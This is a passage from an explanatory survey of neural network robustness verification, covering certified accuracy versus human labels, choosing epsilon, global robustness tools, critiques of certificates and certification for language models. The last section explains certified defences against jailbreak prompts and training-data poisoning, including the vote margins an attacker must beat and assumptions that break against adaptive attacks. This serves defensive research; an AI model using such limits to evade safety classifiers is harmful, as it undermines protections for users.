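A classifier that labeled images as people do could therefore be robust at ε = 0.3 on at most 79 of the 100 images in the program's test. But the best networks have certified accuracies of about 94% at that ε, so some of their certificates must cover altered images that people would label differently. If people read an altered 3 as a 5, a proof that the network still classifies it as a 3 shows that the network misclassifies it.

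Tramèr and colleagues tested a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4 on images altered by a program and by hand. On the 100 images altered by the program, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but matched people's labels only 63% of the time. On the images altered by hand, it matched people's labels 12% of the time. Training for robustness made this mismatch worse. Among the images altered at ε = 0.3 to which people gave a new label, an ordinary network matched people's labels on 33%, and one trained with PGD at ε = 0.3 matched them on none.

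A counterexample can also be misleading at a small ε, usually because the original image was already ambiguous. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks* (2025), Afzal, Gupta and colleagues examined counterexamples that α,β-CROWN found for ordinary MNIST networks at ε = 0.03 and 0.05. They call a counterexample a false positive if a person would accept the network's new answer, such as "6" for a sloppy 0 that also resembles a 6. They checked by hand 695 counterexamples for one network at 0.03. Their counts give 79 false positives, or 11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%.

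The remedy is to let the network give any label that about 30% of a panel of other classifiers assign to the original image. With this looser property, the false positives fell to 3.2% and the number of verified images rose from 294 to 307. Most of the counterexamples were real errors, so ambiguous digits explain only a small part of these networks' failures at 0.03.

### Harmless changes outside the ball

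The ball also leaves out many changes that do not affect what an image shows. Moving a digit sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel white, which is an ℓ∞ change of 1. Brightening a whole image by 0.35 takes it outside a ball of radius 0.3, though the digit stays readable.

Robustness to bounded perturbations carries over to some kinds of image corruption but not others. Mao and colleagues tested their networks on corrupted versions of MNIST and CIFAR-10. Adversarial and certified training helped with blur, noise and pixelation, but networks with ordinary training performed better under changes in brightness and contrast.

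A verifier can handle such changes if someone describes them mathematically. *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* (Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen, 2024) defines each kind of change by a few parameters, such as one brightness level or two shift distances, and verifies over a range of those parameters. In the worked network, adding b to both inputs gives z1 = 2b and z2 = 0. The margin is 0.56 − 2b when b is positive and 0.56 when b is negative, so robustness fails when brightening reaches b = 0.28 but holds under any amount of darkening.

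### Choosing epsilon

The intended use should determine ε before anyone runs the verifier. Le and Cao mention sensor noise as a reason to verify robustness, but they chose values of ε over which certified accuracy fell from high to low. Those values are sensible for a study of variation, but they don't show what ε a camera on Mars would require.

If a sensor has a guaranteed maximum error, ε should equal that error. A camera accurate to within two grey levels gives ε = 2/255 in ℓ∞. Random noise often has no maximum, so ε has to be large enough that the noise rarely exceeds it. If 784 pixels have independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, all of them stay within 4.84σ of their true values 99.9% of the time. If σ is one grey level, ε should be about 4.84/255, or 0.019.

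Different inputs can have different errors. If the worked network's first input is accurate to 0.1 and its second to 0.4, using ε = 0.4 for both falsifies the query. But over the actual error ranges, the minimum margin is 0.56 − 0.1 − 0.4 = 0.06, so the network is robust. Bound propagation works as well on a box with unequal sides as on a cube.

A robustness claim about an attacker should first state what the attacker can change. Someone who puts a sticker on a road sign can change a few pixels completely, so a small ℓ∞ ball is the wrong set. Someone who uploads image files can change every pixel by any amount, and the only limit may be that a person would notice. Then ε is an estimate of what people notice, which an experiment can test. Tramèr and colleagues' method adds another check. If people give a different label to images altered within the chosen ε, that ε is too large for at least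 some inputs.

### Robustness at every input

Global robustness covers all possible inputs at once. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen define it to require that a perturbation of up to ε leaves the class unchanged wherever the network is confident, meaning that the top score leads the next by at least δ. They add the confidence condition because no useful classifier can give the same class to every pair of inputs within ε of each other, since two inputs on either side of a class boundary can be arbitrarily close. Their verifier looks for the smallest δ at which the network meets this definition for a given ε.

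The Lipschitz certificates described earlier give this kind of guarantee. The network in the worked example has L = 2 in ℓ∞, so at ε = 0.25 any input with a lead above 0.5 is robust.

Proving global robustness directly is much harder than proving local robustness because the verifier has to compare two runs of the network on two unknown inputs. *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) applies branch-and-bound to this problem. With a three-hour limit, Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen's verifier left an average gap of 1.9 between its lower and upper bounds on δ, compared with 154.7 for Marabou.

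*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) tracks the two runs of the network together and bounds the difference between them, which gives a tighter bound than bounding each run separately. Its tool verifies networks with one layer of 500 ReLUs or six layers of 50, while the previous method for the same kind of property reached about 15 ReLUs.

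They also weaken the property so that two nearby inputs must have the same class only if the network is confident about both. A small change may then turn a high-confidence "7" into a low-confidence "1", but not into a high-confidence "1". This suits a system that sends low-confidence cases to a person, but it would give little assurance in one that acts on every prediction.

Global definitions of robustness include inputs that nobody will ever see, such as random static, because no one has a formula that defines which images are meaningful. A failure on static can therefore raise δ for every other input. Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen, whose tool verifies groups of balls together, aim for local robustness in all the balls that matter to the designer, a goal between robustness in a single ball and global robustness.

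### The argument over norm-ball certificates

The main argument for certificates is that defences without them keep failing. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes an arms race in which a stronger attack seems to follow every new defence. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network looked robust in ℓ2 until Croce and Hein attacked it with a better method. A sound certificate ends this cycle for the threat it covers, because it also applies to attacks not yet invented.

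Cullen and colleagues reply that certificates cover too narrow a threat to amount to security. An attacker needs only one change that works and can switch to another norm, rotate the image or tamper with the training data. They worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to drop other protections, and that certificates could become "security theater". They warn that a published radius helps attackers by showing them where not to search, and recommend giving certificates only to trusted users.

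They accept the objection that partial protection is better than none, but think that a false sense of security could outweigh the benefit. To the objection that certificates are for specialists, who know the certificates' limits, they reply that the people who rely on the systems often aren't specialists.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that working towards robustness in norm balls may be "inherently futile" as a way to stop adversarial examples in general. No simple distance matches human judgement, so a ball large enough to include all harmless changes will also include some that alter the input's meaning.

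These objections are strongest for images that an attacker controls. They are much weaker for a controller with five sensor readings and known error limits, where the actual threat is the box of possible readings and a proof over that box establishes what an engineer needs to know. Cullen and colleagues' worry about complacency is really about how people describe certificates, and stating the norm, radius and inputs with every result would address much of it. Network size is a separate limit, as the networks in competition benchmarks are still far smaller than the models most people now use.

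### What is possible for language models

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so an attacker cannot change its input by a small amount such as 0.01. The nearest equivalent of ε is the number of tokens or characters changed, but even a change that looks harmless can reduce accuracy. In *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*, Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) reduced the accuracy of a Llama model with about a billion parameters by 29.8% by splitting the same text into tokens in unusual ways, without changing any letters.

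Randomised smoothing can still give certificates, because it needs only the model's answers. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) uses it to label prompts as safe or harmful. The classifier sees many random selections of k tokens from a prompt of N tokens and takes a vote. If an attacker changes R tokens, the probability that a selection contains none of them is

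C(N − R, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

If three tokens in a 100-token prompt are changed, a random selection of 20 tokens contains none of them with probability 0.508. The attacker can therefore affect up to 49.2% of the votes, so the result is safe only if the winning label had more than 99.2% before the attack. Selecting 10 tokens instead lowers that requirement to about 77%, but gives the classifier less text to judge from. To withstand 20 changed tokens, each selection could contain only three tokens, which is rarely enough to tell whether a prompt is harmful.

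*CluCERT* (2025) certifies answers against word substitutions on film review classification, news article classification and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. All these tasks have short answers that can be chosen by vote.

Other guarantees depend on assumptions about the attacker. SmoothLLM defends against attacks by randomly changing characters in copies of a prompt to disrupt any text an attacker has added. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) certifies this defence on the assumption that changing at least k characters of the added text makes the attack fail with some minimum probability. Developers estimate that probability from known attacks, so the assumption may not hold for a new kind of attack. The certificate also assumes that the attacker can't adapt to the random changes.

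*Harnessing non-adversarial robustness in large language models* (2026) studies random changes to a prompt that keep its meaning, with no attacker choosing them. It finds that these changes shift the model's internal outputs in a consistent direction. Correcting the shift raises the share of examples with a certificate, but the certificates cover only random variation.

Long answers are harder to certify. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) explains that changing one output token affects the probabilities of all later tokens. A certificate that required identical text would also count a harmless rewording as a failure. The paper instead certifies that the model won't produce particular harmful outputs if someone tampers with its training data. This certificate doesn't cover tampering with the prompt.

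For language models that also take images, a certificate can cover the image encoder. According to *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), certifying the whole system remains difficult, including how it combines text with images, writes its answer and follows instructions. A proof that an image's encoding is stable therefore does not show that the model will respond safely to the image.
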